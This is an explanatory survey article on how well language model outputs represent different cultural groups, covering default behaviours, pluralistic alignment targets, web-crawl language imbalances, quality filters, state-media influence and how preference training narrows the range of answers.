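# Cultural representativeness of language model outputs across user groups

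## What it means for a model's outputs to represent a group

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. People in many countries now use the same few models to write, study and get advice. A model's cultural representativeness is how closely the range of its outputs matches the range of views, norms or styles in a specified group of people. Researchers study it because the text and human judgements used to train models come unevenly from the world's languages, countries and social groups.

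A hypothetical student writes a school essay on whether her town should close its main street to cars. She describes the street and what happened in two other towns, answers a shopkeeper's objection, and gives her view in the last paragraph. When she asks a chatbot to improve the essay, it moves her thesis to the first line.

The student named no country, school or reader, so the chatbot's standard came from somewhere other than her request. Her teacher may share that standard, or may want pupils to lead the reader towards a conclusion and so find the new version blunt. This example is not evidence about whether real models favour an early thesis. Such a standard could come from the way developers make a chatbot.

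### Why a model has a default

In the first stage, pretraining, a developer adjusts the model until it predicts a very large corpus of text well. The resulting base model has no single style and continues whatever text it is given, whether a sermon or a forum quarrel. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example conversations and collect preference data, which are records of which of two or more answers a rater judged better. They may also train it to follow a written set of principles. The people who write, label or rate text for post-training are called annotators.

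Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a typical training process. The model is trained on public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, then post-trained towards the values in a document the company calls a constitution. Hired workers contribute by choosing between answers. The card also warns briefly that output quality varies by language.

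Post-training settles the model on one of the many characters it could play. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles and recorded the models' internal activity during each. The largest difference between roles ran from bards and ghosts at one end to reviewers and consultants at the other, with the ordinary assistant close to the consultants. They found much the same pattern in the only model whose base version they could check, so post-training seems to select a character whose elements the model had already learned from its pretraining text. Lu and colleagues did not test essay form, so their study does not show whether the assistant's closeness to consultants, who put their recommendation first, explains the student's essay.

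A model's default output is what it produces when the prompt names no culture, country or style. Some default is unavoidable. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, gives the example of a request for code, where the assistant could explain the code at length or just supply it. OpenAI sets many such defaults in advance to make behaviour more predictable. It lets users and developers override them, and concedes that they "will not work for all users and contexts". The right to override is less useful to someone who does not know that a choice was made. Our student could have asked the chatbot to leave her thesis at the end, but only if she had realised that the chatbot might move it.

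### Four abilities that look alike

Knowing facts about a culture, writing in its language, imitating it on request and defaulting to its norms are separate things, but people often treat success at one as proof of another. A model might know that some school traditions put the thesis late in an essay, write the student's language without mistakes, and produce a fine late-thesis essay when told to, yet still move her thesis to the top when she doesn't say where it should go.

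The easiest gap to show is between the language of a question and the country a model assumes by default. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) wrote 44 questions whose answers depend on where the asker lives, such as the emergency phone number or the legal drinking age. They put the questions to 32 models in 12 languages without naming a place. In languages other than English, the answer for the United States appeared in 50% of responses, although it matched only 26% of the correct local answers. When asked in French when the constitution was signed, one model gave the date for the U.S. Constitution, 17 September 1787.

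That doubling overstates the problem somewhat. The measure counts a US answer anywhere in a response, so a model that lists the rules of several countries, including the US, scores as biased along with one that gives only the American rule. On average, 17.5% of responses gave both the correct local answer and the US one, while 6.5% replaced the local answer with the US one. In a further 8.7%, the model chose the US-compatible answer where several were valid. Post-training made the US answer more common, and this increase was closely associated with models listing more answers. The pattern looks more like a fixed tendency to mention the US than ignorance of other countries.

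A model's default outputs can also fail to reflect cultural knowledge that the model has. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025), Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is. It answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered green, the colour of most pumpkins there. In a larger test with Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali, models usually did more than ten percentage points better when the prompt stated the user's country than when the language was the only clue. Adding a single local word to the prompt, such as the name of a dish, closed much of the gap.

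When users state their country, which is called cultural prompting, a model can produce text that is recognisably Turkish, for example, but leaves out most of the ways Turkish people write. When Veselovsky and colleagues had models write short stories, naming the country made the stories more alike and, as judged by another model, more stereotyped. The loss of variety was small (for GPT-4o, average similarity between stories rose from 0.317 to 0.324), but it occurred in all five models.

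Improving a model's ability in a language does not reliably bring it closer to the values of that language's speakers. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) found that language ability and closeness to speakers' values rose together in one family of models but not in another.

The division into four is coarse. In *CultureMINE*, Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026) sorted more than 375 papers and identified nine cultural capabilities, including translation, predicting survey answers and avoiding culturally specific harm. Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026), in *From annotation to reasoning*, would add interpretation, because explaining an ironic use of a proverb takes more than knowing the proverb. For representation, though, the default matters most, because it is what people get when they ask in the ordinary way.

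### Comparing two distributions

Whether a default represents a group depends on proportions, so a single answer is not enough to judge it. Suppose that 60 of the 100 teachers in the student's district want the thesis first and 40 want it last. If the chatbot receives her essay 100 times and moves the thesis to the top every time, its output matches the majority's preference but still misrepresents the district, because the view of the other 40 teachers never appears.

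Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the condition for a match as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

Here x is a question, y an answer and g a stated group. P_H is the share of people in the group who give that answer, and P_M is the share of the model's responses that give it. A common measure of the mismatch is total variation distance, which is half the sum, over all answers, of the absolute differences between the two shares. It runs from 0 (identical shares) to 1 (no answers in common). For the imaginary district, the differences are 0.4 and 0.4, so the distance is half their sum, or 0.4.

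To represent a group, a model's outputs must match the distribution of the group's answers, because groups with different opinions can have the same average. For example, a group in which everyone picks 3 on a five-point scale has the same average as one split evenly between 1 and 5.

The choice of g can also change whether a model appears representative. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size, one choosing option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. The model chooses A 20% of the time for the first group and 80% for the second. Over the whole population, both people and model choose A half the time, so the distance is zero, but within each group it is 0.6. A claim that a model "represents Indians" or "represents teachers" could therefore be true of the group as a whole even if it is false for every subgroup. Dividing the population into smaller groups helps only up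 to a point, because each group's estimates then rest on fewer respondents.

Some questions should get the same answer every time. In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, Dhingra (2026) argues that whether variety in outputs is good or bad depends on the task. If a model gives two different answers to "Who is the CEO of Microsoft?", at least one is wrong. When a model answers a question about managing chronic pain, the safe dose should stay the same across responses, but the treatments it suggests can reasonably vary. Essay structure can mostly vary too.

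### Three targets for a developer

Where variety is legitimate, a developer still has to decide how to handle it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) sets out three kinds of pluralism, which later literature has largely adopted.

Overton pluralism means showing the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the set of policies that a public considers acceptable at a given time. A chatbot helping a student with an essay, for example, would explain that some readers expect the claim first and others expect it last, and perhaps offer both versions. But someone must decide which answers are reasonable. Too loose a standard produces false balance, and too strict a standard again leaves out some groups' answers.

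Steerable pluralism means faithfully following the perspective that the user names. If a student mentions that her examiners prefer the thesis late in an essay, the model leaves it there. This helps people who know what to ask for, but it can also lead to caricature, because a broad label such as "Asian reader" gives the model little to follow except a stereotype.

Distributional pluralism means that a model gives each answer as often as the population does. Across all the students in the district, the chatbot would move the thesis 60% of the time. This makes little sense for an individual student, whose answer would be decided by chance. It makes more sense when a model stands in for a population, such as when researchers test a survey on a model before giving it to people. Sorensen and colleagues also point out that harmful opinions would appear in proportion to their popularity, that for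 many open-ended questions there is no record of how often people give each answer, and that it is unclear which population a general-purpose chatbot should match.

These targets can conflict, so a promise of cultural fit means little unless it specifies which one is meant. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) commits the company to AI that is locally relevant, which includes "reflecting cultural norms and values". Meeting any of the three targets could satisfy that commitment. Research has covered the three unevenly. Of the 70 works that Wu and Bodhwani reviewed up to October 2026, 29 stated both a target and a real human group to measure against. Only four of those tested Overton pluralism, and none did so for a particular country or subgroup. Overton pluralism is arguably the best fit for the student, who never named a group.

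### What researchers measure in place of culture

Judging whether outputs represent a group assumes that someone can say who is in the group and what its members think. Culture is hard to define, and most studies do not try. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, read 90 papers and found that none explicitly defined culture. The papers instead used proxies, most often region or language to identify the group, and values, food or names to represent its culture. Proxies are a sensible way to make this research practical, but a study goes wrong when it treats one as a complete measure of culture. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) calls such proxies "partial windows".

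Country is the most convenient stand-in for a cultural group, but it hides the most variation. *Common to Whom?* (Madhusudan, More and colleagues, 2026) asked people from five regions of India about everyday customs. For example, the usual gift for new parents was jewellery in the North, bangles in the South, and clothes in the East and West. Of the 132 questions on which every region had a clear answer, all five agreed on only 52 (39.4%). The exact figure is somewhat uncertain because each region had only five respondents and the scoring counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as disagreement. But strict scoring doesn't explain differences such as harvest games that involve bulls in one region and kites in another. When the questions named no region, eight recent models picked Central and North Indian answers 30–40% more often than an even choice would give, so a model's default can favour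 one part of a country.

A region is only a proxy for a cultural group. Two students in the same city, one at a private English-language school and the other at a state school that teaches in the local language, may learn different ideas of what makes a good essay. People in the same region also differ by class, dialect, religion and caste. Adilazuarda and colleagues give caste as an example of what the field overlooks because it takes its social categories from Western debates about diversity.

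Language can be too broad to identify a cultural group. French, for example, is an official language in 29 countries. A researcher who assumes that a question in Danish comes from Denmark will usually be right, but assuming that a question in French comes from France overlooks French speakers in countries such as Haiti and Mali. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that models' answers also lean towards the more populous countries that share a language. In Spanish, Spain and Mexico were over-represented, while Honduras and Bolivia were under-represented.

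Questions about food, names and festivals are easy to score, but they test only knowledge. A model can answer every question about a group's festivals correctly and still give advice that no one in the group would give. Survey answers come closer to capturing a group's norms, but they record what people tell an interviewer in response to set questions, which differs from how those people argue, teach or comfort a friend.

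Researchers most often use the World Values Survey (WVS) in this way. It is a repeated study of what people in many countries believe about family, work, religion, politics and morality. The WVS and its European counterpart together cover adults in 92 countries, with samples that match each country's population by gender, age, education and religion. Some scholars doubt that answers from different countries are fully comparable. The survey also doesn't cover where a thesis belongs in an essay.

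The term WEIRD, which also recurs in this literature, stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Psychologists use it for the populations that their field has studied most and too readily treated as representative of humanity in general. AI researchers borrowed it for models whose default outputs resemble the views of those populations, a pattern that several of the survey studies report. The label is useful but imprecise, because many people in rich democracies are neither rich nor highly educated, and a model can misrepresent them too.

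## Which languages and groups the training text contains, and what that changes

The label WEIRD suggests that models answer like educated Westerners because educated Westerners wrote most of the text they learned from. There is plenty of evidence that training text over-represents some groups. It is much harder to establish that this causes the slant in the outputs, because a language with little text online usually also gets fewer annotators, fewer tests and less attention from developers.

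### From the writer to the crawl

Most pretraining text comes from web pages, and the people who publish them are not a representative sample of the people who speak a language. Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* that the people who write most of a country's online text can differ from their compatriots in age, class and gender. Where the state censors the internet, people may also publish something other than what they would tell an interviewer in private. Languages also differ in how much of the web they make up. In the figures that Kazemi and colleagues used, German had about 95 million native speakers and 5.4% of the world's websites, while Hindi had about 350 million and 0.04%, so German had roughly 500 times as many websites per native speaker. The Hindi figure understates India's presence on the web because many Indians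 publish in English.

Developers rarely collect all these pages themselves. Many start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that has saved copies of web pages since 2008. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) lists T5, GPT-3, BLOOM and Falcon among the older models trained on processed versions of it, and open Chinese corpora such as OSCAR and MAP-CC also draw on it. A community the crawl misses is therefore likely to be missing from many corpora.

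Common Crawl's crawler starts with a seed list of addresses and follows links. It obeys the instructions that site owners leave for crawlers and tries not to overload any one server, so, as Common Crawl warns, the archive tends to under-represent highly ranked sites. Most of its pages come from small sites. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) grouped the archive's domains into tiers by how well connected they were through links from other sites. The two least connected tiers held 99% of domains and 70.5% of pages, and included the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor.

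Since October 2024, Common Crawl has also asked volunteers to suggest web addresses in languages other than English. In one progress report, it counted 266 contributions from 67 people, which had added just over 4,700 addresses. This helps languages that are almost absent from the archive, but it is a tiny addition to billions of pages.

Common Crawl counts languages by running each HTML page through a program that recognises 160 languages and recording the page's main one. The world has more than 7,000 languages, so most cannot appear in the counts under their own names. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, also notes that the counts probably understate languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Tigrinya. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) compares Common Crawl's page figures for July 2026 with website figures for the same month from W3Techs, a service that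 surveys the technology of websites.

| Language | Share of websites | Share of crawled pages |
|---|---|---|
| English | 49.6% | 40.58% |
| Turkish | 1.6% | 1.35% |
| Persian | 0.9% | 0.70% |
| Arabic | 0.6% | 0.65% |

No other language has a share close to that of English. A month earlier, W3Techs (2026) ranked Spanish second, at 6.1% of websites, with German at 6.0%. Arabic has more speakers than Turkish and Persian combined but a smaller share than either. Neither measurement counts words, which are what a model trains on.

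A finished corpus can have quite different language proportions from the crawl it was made from. FineWeb, which is in English, and FineWeb-2, which covers other languages, are open corpora made from Common Crawl that together hold 30.9 billion documents. Penedo and colleagues, who built them, report about 5 billion documents in FineWeb-2, so roughly five-sixths of the combined collection is English, compared with 40.58% of the crawl. Much of this difference comes from how they removed duplicates. They removed repeated English pages only within each crawl, but removed repeated pages in other languages across all crawls. An English page saved in ten different months can therefore appear ten times, while a Turkish page can appear only once.

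Some languages have very little training text. The older corpus mC4 covers 101 languages, but *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it contains 2.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English and only 600,000 of Javanese, a language with tens of millions of speakers. That amount of Javanese would fill a few novels. The text in languages with so little of it is also much noisier than the English text.

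When a language has so little text, one publisher can supply most of it. *Infini-News* (2026), an index of 1.3 billion news articles from Common Crawl, shows millions of new articles a month in each of English, Spanish, Russian, German and Italian. Monthly counts for the five small languages it plots are four to six orders of magnitude lower. In some months the crawl finds only one eligible publisher in such a language, and in others it finds none.

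*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which draws on 118 million articles from state media, finds that state outlets make up a substantial share of all web data in several small languages, up to 17.8% in Uyghur. States also differ in what they publish for foreign readers. Russia's English-language state outlets cover international affairs broadly, while Ukraine's keep mostly to Ukraine, so a model could learn about third countries in English from Russian state media without a Ukrainian counterpart.

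### What filters keep within one language

A raw crawl is full of menus, spam and error messages, so developers filter it before training. The simplest filters use lists of banned sites and words. The builders of C4, an English corpus that many older models used, relied on such lists. *Reflections and New Directions* describes the result as heavily skewed towards Wikipedia, patents and United States news. A word list can remove a page of sexual health advice along with pornography.

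Other filters use a classifier, a small program that a developer trains to tell text chosen as a model of quality from ordinary web pages. The developer then keeps the pages that score highly, so the choice of reference text determines what the filter treats as good writing. Gururangan and colleagues tested this in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022). They rebuilt the kind of filter OpenAI had used for GPT-3, with Wikipedia, books and popular web pages as the reference text, and ran it on articles from American high-school newspapers. Newspapers from larger schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas scored higher. The scores did not correspond to factual accuracy or literary acclaim, so the filter was not measuring quality in the usual sense.

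A small difference in scores can substantially change each group's share of the training text. Suppose two groups of students write the same amount, and a filter with no rule about who the writers are keeps 30% of one group's pages and 20% of the other's. The first group now has 60% of the remaining text. If a second such filter keeps pages at the same rates, that share rises to 69%.

Lucy and colleagues extended the method beyond schools in *AboutMe* (2024). They collected "about me" pages from 10.3 million websites, where people describe their work and where they come from, and ran them through ten filters. Some of the quality filters in effect selected pages by topic. Filters meant to keep all English pages missed some English from certain parts of the world, presumably because the detectors had been trained on other varieties.

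Newer audits cover far more text but provide less information about its writers. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to attach a country to every document in FineWeb and FineWeb-2. They used only clues in the web address, such as a national ending like .dk or a language code in the path, and could assign a region to 25.61% of documents. They then checked a sample of the addresses with the most confident labels. Among the pages that declared a region, only 41.4% of the labels matched it. A page's hosting company, writer and readers can all be in different countries, and Al Ghussin and colleagues warn against treating the labels as the author's location.

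An auditor cannot name even a likely country for about three-quarters of one of the best documented corpora in the world. Class, caste and schooling are even harder to identify. The high-school newspapers were informative because each came with a school and a postcode, which ordinary web pages lack.

### Changing the proportions

After filtering, a developer can still decide how often the model sees each language. A common rule is

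p_i ∝ q_i^α

Here q_i is a language's share of the corpus, p_i is its share of the training samples, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer picks. The symbol ∝ means the results are scaled to add up to 1. Each language keeps its corpus share when α = 1, and every language gets the same share when α = 0, however little text it has.

If a corpus has 98% of its text in one language and 2% in another, and α is 0.3, raising each share to the power α gives 0.98^0.3 ≈ 0.994 and 0.02^0.3 ≈ 0.309. The smaller language's share of training is then 0.309 / (0.994 + 0.309), or about 24%. An α of 0.7 would raise its share less, to about 6%.

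The rule creates no new text. If the training run is as long as the corpus, the model is now trained on each document in the small language about 12 times on average, while more than a fifth of the text in the large language goes unused. A model learns less from each repetition and may start to memorise. Repetition also magnifies any peculiarities in the small language's text. If 17.8% of it came from state media, that share stays the same within the language, but the model is now trained on those articles about 12 times. The rule also doesn't change the balance within a language. For example, giving Spanish more weight doesn't increase Honduras's small share of Spanish text.

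Developers who want more text in a small language can translate English documents into it or have a model write new ones. Models can learn grammar and vocabulary from either. But a Javanese translation of an American parenting column still contains American advice, so a corpus can become more balanced by language without including any more writing by Javanese parents.

Some model-written text enters the training data without anyone planning it. Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of crawlable pages contained text that a model had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. Detectors of such text make many mistakes, and the estimate corrects for them partly by using their false-positive rate on pages from before chatbots. Such text was more common on English pages than on pages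 in other languages. It was also more common in the least connected tier of the web (27.5% of pages) than at the centre (11.6%). AI text has therefore spread furthest on small sites, such as those of rabbit breeders and roofing contractors, that might otherwise have supplied local ways of writing. A new model trained on these pages learns partly from the default outputs of older models.

### Testing whether the text is the cause

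If a model gives American-sounding answers to questions in Swahili, the cause could be the scarcity of Swahili text, post-training by people who worked in English, a badly translated survey, or web pages that the model looked up while answering. Tests of the training-text explanation differ mainly in how many of the other explanations they rule out. A correlation across languages rules out almost none, and comparing models from different countries is not much better. Asking one model the same question in several languages is a stronger test because the developer stays the same. The strongest tests change only the text a model learns from.

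Kazemi and colleagues reported the best-known correlation between the number of websites in a language and models' error rates on questions about values. They put 94 questions from the World Values Survey to two older OpenAI models in 21 languages, telling the model to answer as a citizen of the relevant country. An answer counted as an error if it missed the national average by at least half of that average. The number of websites in a language, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 72% of the variance in error rates for GPT-4-turbo and 44% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's error rates were more than five times higher in the languages with the least text than in those with the most.

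These numbers are large, but they cover only 21 languages, and the measure of error can count a small miss while ignoring a larger one. On a ten-point scale, answering 3 where the average is 2 counts as an error, but answering 5 where the average is 8 does not. The bigger problem is that the languages with the fewest websites, such as Hausa, Shona and Amharic, are also spoken in countries whose values differ more from American ones. A model that answered every question like an American would do worse in Ethiopia than in Germany however much Amharic it was trained on, and would produce much the same correlation.

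The link to web presence was much weaker in the later model, although both models came from OpenAI and the web's mix of languages cannot have changed much between them. Error rates in languages with less text fell by about ten percentage points relative to those in languages with plenty of text. Kazemi and colleagues suspect that OpenAI used new data and methods. If so, the web's mix of languages constrains a developer less than the 72% suggests.

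If training on more text in a language gives a model its speakers' values, then models that are better at Danish should also give answers closer to those of Danes. Rystrøm and colleagues chose Danish and Dutch partly because each is used mainly in one country. Values learned in pretraining should lead to answers typical of Danes when the questions are in Danish, even though Danish is a small part of the text, while values from post-training, which is mostly in English, should lead to answers typical of Americans. They had each model simulate the replies of ten random people, rather than give its own opinion, and compared the share in favour with the share in the survey.

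Language skill and closeness to the survey rose together only in Google's Gemma family. Rystrøm and colleagues found no consistent pattern in OpenAI's models or in OLMo, an open family from the research institute AI2. In an earlier version of the study, which did not include OLMo, a model's consistency when asked the same thing repeatedly predicted its closeness to the survey better than its language skill did. Some apparent gains in cultural fit may therefore come from less noisy answers. Language skill is also an imperfect measure of the amount of training text in a language, since a larger model can be better at Danish without training on more Danish. The result is therefore only weak evidence of what a different mix of training text would do.

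### Chinese and Western models

Chinese and American models are an obvious comparison because they presumably learn from different mixes of text. Kan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, found that Western models consistently ranked autonomy highly and Chinese models favoured harmony. They attribute this to pretraining followed by human feedback. That is plausible, but comparing finished models cannot show how much each stage contributed, or separate their effects from those of the content rules that Chinese companies have to follow.

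A model's country of origin does not reliably predict what it will say. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to models from several countries. Some Chinese models criticised the Chinese government freely. When asked whether China violates human rights, for example, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and cited documentation by the United Nations and others.

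Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, had an American, a Polish and a Chinese model answer a survey question as 63 kinds of people, each defined by country, sex, age and education. The question was how important God is in their lives, on a scale from 1 to 10. They scored each model by how far its answers would have to move along the scale to match those of real respondents, with 0 for a perfect match and 1 for the worst possible. The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, scored 0.436 on China, the worst result for any model on any country, so models don't necessarily take on the outlook of their home country. About half of Chinese respondents choose 1, but Qwen mostly answered 7 or 8 whoever it was supposed to be.

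This result comes from one question and three fairly small models, of which Qwen was by far the smallest. The survey had no Polish data, so the study used Slovak data instead. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the simple idea that training on Chinese text gives a model Chinese values. Czolgowski and Iyasele think Qwen has a stock response, perhaps from post-training, that overrides whatever it learned about China.

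### One model, several languages

Asking the same model the same question in two languages keeps the developer and its rules fixed. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) makes the fullest use of this design. The team asked commercial models about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English. Nine annotators compared the answers without knowing each one's original language, and judged the Chinese one more favourable to China in 75.3% of cases. Questions from real users produced the same pattern. Across 37 countries where one language dominates, answers in that language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free. The audits date from 2023 and 2024, but the team has since repeated them on current models and found that the gap between languages remains.

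Comparing answers across query languages cannot by itself show that training text is responsible, so Waight and colleagues also searched an open training corpus, CulturaX. They looked in its Chinese part for runs of five words that matched news the Chinese state had scripted or coordinated. They found 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate reached 24%. Material that makes up little of a corpus can therefore make up much of its text on the topic a user asks about. Given the first half of a distinctive state-media phrase, commercial models completed it 3–10% of the time, at least as often as they completed ordinary web text. The companies therefore probably trained on such material, though outsiders cannot check this directly.

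Many current chatbots search the web before they answer, which complicates this design. In August 2026 the Japan Institute of International Affairs, a think tank, asked nine models 15 disputed questions about Japan and China in three languages. According to the Taiwanese news report *日智庫：中文問AI 三成答案偏中* (陳, 2026), 33.8% of answers in Chinese matched the Chinese government's position, compared with 21.6% in English and 16.8% in Japanese. But the models also cited their sources, and 22.0% of the sources cited for the Chinese answers were sites with China's .cn domain. For English questions, the models cited Chinese state and party media 690 times and the 19 main Japanese news organisations only 99 times. Most large Japanese newspapers block AI crawlers. On topics where more than 60% of citations went to Japanese government sites, such as the water released from Fukushima, at most 1% of answers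 took the Chinese side.

A model with balanced training text could still give slanted answers if it can read news from only one side. Rules added by the developer may also slant answers. When asked about serious human rights abuses in Xinjiang, the Chinese model Kimi, one of the nine models, denied them in nine of ten Chinese answers and refused to answer all ten times in Japanese and all ten times in English. Training text might explain the denials, but 20 refusals out of 20 look more like the result of a developer's rule.

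The proportions of the training text do not predict every bias. Sources in mainland China dominate Chinese text, so if proportions alone determined bias, a Chinese model should lean towards Beijing at least as much in Chinese as in English. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on the sovereignty of Taiwan and found that DeepSeek's bias towards Beijing was 40 percentage points higher in English. The paper suggests that the developer may have tuned the model's English answers for a foreign audience, but labels this explanation speculative.

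### Changing what the model reads

*Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) came closer to isolating the effect of pretraining. It compared models' answers with survey responses from Egypt and the United States. Models matched a country's respondents better when the question was in that country's main language, and when the pretraining data contained a larger share of the languages of that culture. One of the models was AceGPT, which its developers had adapted to Arabic. However, developers who add Arabic text to a model usually add Arabic instructions and preference data too, so models like this differ from other models in more than pretraining.

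An experimenter can avoid that problem by training a single model further. Czolgowski and Iyasele did so with Bielik, the Polish model in their comparison. They picked the five groups it represented worst, all of them American, and trained it on those groups' most common answers to 236 survey questions, none of which concerned religion. Training on the resulting 1,180 examples took under 15 minutes on one processor. When they asked the model again about the importance of God, its distance from the five groups had fallen by 16.8% on average, with a decrease for every group. Since the added training included no answers about religion, the model must have learned something more general.

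After training, the groups that Bielik represented worst were all elderly Chinese people, and none of the original five were still among them. The error had largely moved from one population to another, which an average over all 63 groups would have hidden. The choice of training answers may also limit the method, because a model that learns only the most common answer in each group learns to leave out the minority's view.

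The experiment shows that a little local data can change a model's answers, but not that a lack of such data caused the wrong answers. The kind of data also matters. Czolgowski and Iyasele recount an earlier experiment by Jinnai, who trained one model on English text that reflected Japanese moral norms and another on Japanese text that reflected Western ones. The model trained on English text came closer to Japanese norms. Counting the languages in a corpus is therefore a poor way to predict whose values a model will pick up, and translating a text into Japanese does not make it reflect Japanese values.

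The pretraining experiment by Waight and colleagues separates the effect of training text from other causes better than the other designs here. They took Llama-2-13b, an open model from 2023, and continued its pretraining, the same kind of learning that builds a base model, on news coordinated by the Chinese state. They had found the same kind of text in CulturaX. After as few as 6,400 documents, the retrained model's answers in Chinese were more pro-government than the original's nearly 80% of the time. Annotators, content rules and web search cannot explain this difference, because the two models differed only in the text they were trained on.

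The experiment gave Llama those documents together at the end of its training, whereas in a commercial model's training data they are scattered among billions of others. Later post-training may also weaken or strengthen their effect. The experiment measured favour towards one government, a subject on which state media are plentiful and unanimous. Text about how to raise children or organise an essay is neither, so the same number of documents might have much less effect.

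The retrained model's answers also changed in languages other than Chinese, most of all in those with similar writing systems, which share some tokens with Chinese. This makes a language's share of the training text harder to interpret. Many of the views a model expresses in a language with very little training text may come from text in another language, and adding documents in a large language can change the answers that speakers of a smaller one receive.

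## How training on human preferences narrows the range of answers

Post-training reinforces some of the views a model learned in pretraining and discourages others, so a view can be common in the pretraining text but almost absent from the model's default output. The size of this effect depends on who judges the answers and how the training procedure handles disagreement among the judges.

### Who decides what a good answer is

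Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers. Whoever writes the examples sets a standard for length, tone and structure before anyone compares one answer with another. The writer is often another model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes how AI2 trained its open Olmo 3 models. One version, Think, learned from about 2.3 million worked answers by two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. AI2 made another version, Instruct, by training the result further on about 2.2 million examples from several sources, including three OpenAI models. These examples reflect the taste of whoever trained the source models, so the people who set the standard are at least one step removed and hard to trace.

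Next, the developer collects preference data from raters. OpenAI reported that the raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) reports that most later datasets of human preferences were released without this information about their raters. Rater groups can also be small. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that 115 raters made the 169,352 comparisons in HH, an older open dataset from Anthropic, and that the comparisons were all in English. Some developers use no human raters at this step. GPT-4 made the comparisons for three of the four chat models that Ryan and colleagues studied.

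The developer can then train a reward model, a program that predicts which answers raters would prefer, and use it to score millions of answers that no rater will see. It may also score answers on subjects the raters never considered. Ryan and colleagues had Starling, an open reward model, score each of 181 countries as the answer to 554 opinion questions, such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking closely matched American public opinion in a 2017 Gallup poll (rank correlation 0.93). But the chat model trained with these rewards showed little sign of the same ranking, probably because such questions rarely came up in its training. A skewed reward model may therefore do little harm on topics absent from the training prompts.

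In the optimisation step, the developer adjusts the chat model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Engineers choose the size of the penalty. A common shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model on the preference data without a separate reward model.

Written principles can replace some of the raters' work. In Anthropic's constitutional AI method, a model judges and revises answers according to a list of principles, so the company's staff decide what counts as good. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this as more transparent than "opaque choices by crowdworkers", since anyone can read and dispute the principles. However, a model still has to interpret phrases such as "least discriminatory" in particular cases, and its earlier training affects how it does so.

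### How pooling turns a majority into near-unanimity

Suppose raters compare two versions of the student's essay, A with the thesis first and B with the thesis last. Of the raters, 80% went to schools that teach the first form, and they choose A with probability 0.9. The other 20% learned the second form and choose A with probability 0.2. If the developer pools all the ratings, the share of comparisons that A wins is

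p = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns pairwise choices into scores:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two answers, and e is the base of natural logarithms. Solving for the gap between the rewards gives r_A − r_B = ln(0.76/0.24) ≈ 1.15.

Optimisation looks for the model with the highest average reward after subtracting the penalty. The best possible model satisfies

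π(A)/π(B) = [π₀(A)/π₀(B)] × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

where π₀ is the probability of an answer before optimisation, π is its probability afterwards, and β is the weight of the penalty. A small β lets the model move far from its starting point. If A and B start out equally likely and β = 0.2, the ratio is (0.76/0.24)^5 ≈ 318, so the model gives A about 99.7% of the time. B won 24% of the comparisons but now makes up 0.3% of the answers.

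Pooling the ratings hides the split between the two groups. The reward gap would have been the same if every rater had chosen A 76% of the time. Optimisation then exaggerates the pooled preference. With β = 1, the model would have given A 76% of the time, in line with the ratings. The model's starting point matters much less than β. At the original β, a model that at first gave A only 10% of the time would still end up giving it 97% of the time.

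The example assumes that there are only two possible answers, the reward model fits the ratings exactly, the prompt gives no clue to the user's group, and training reaches its mathematical optimum. Real training meets none of these conditions fully, so the 99.7% figure does not predict its results. But Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier research in which training on a single reward made majority preferences almost totally dominant.

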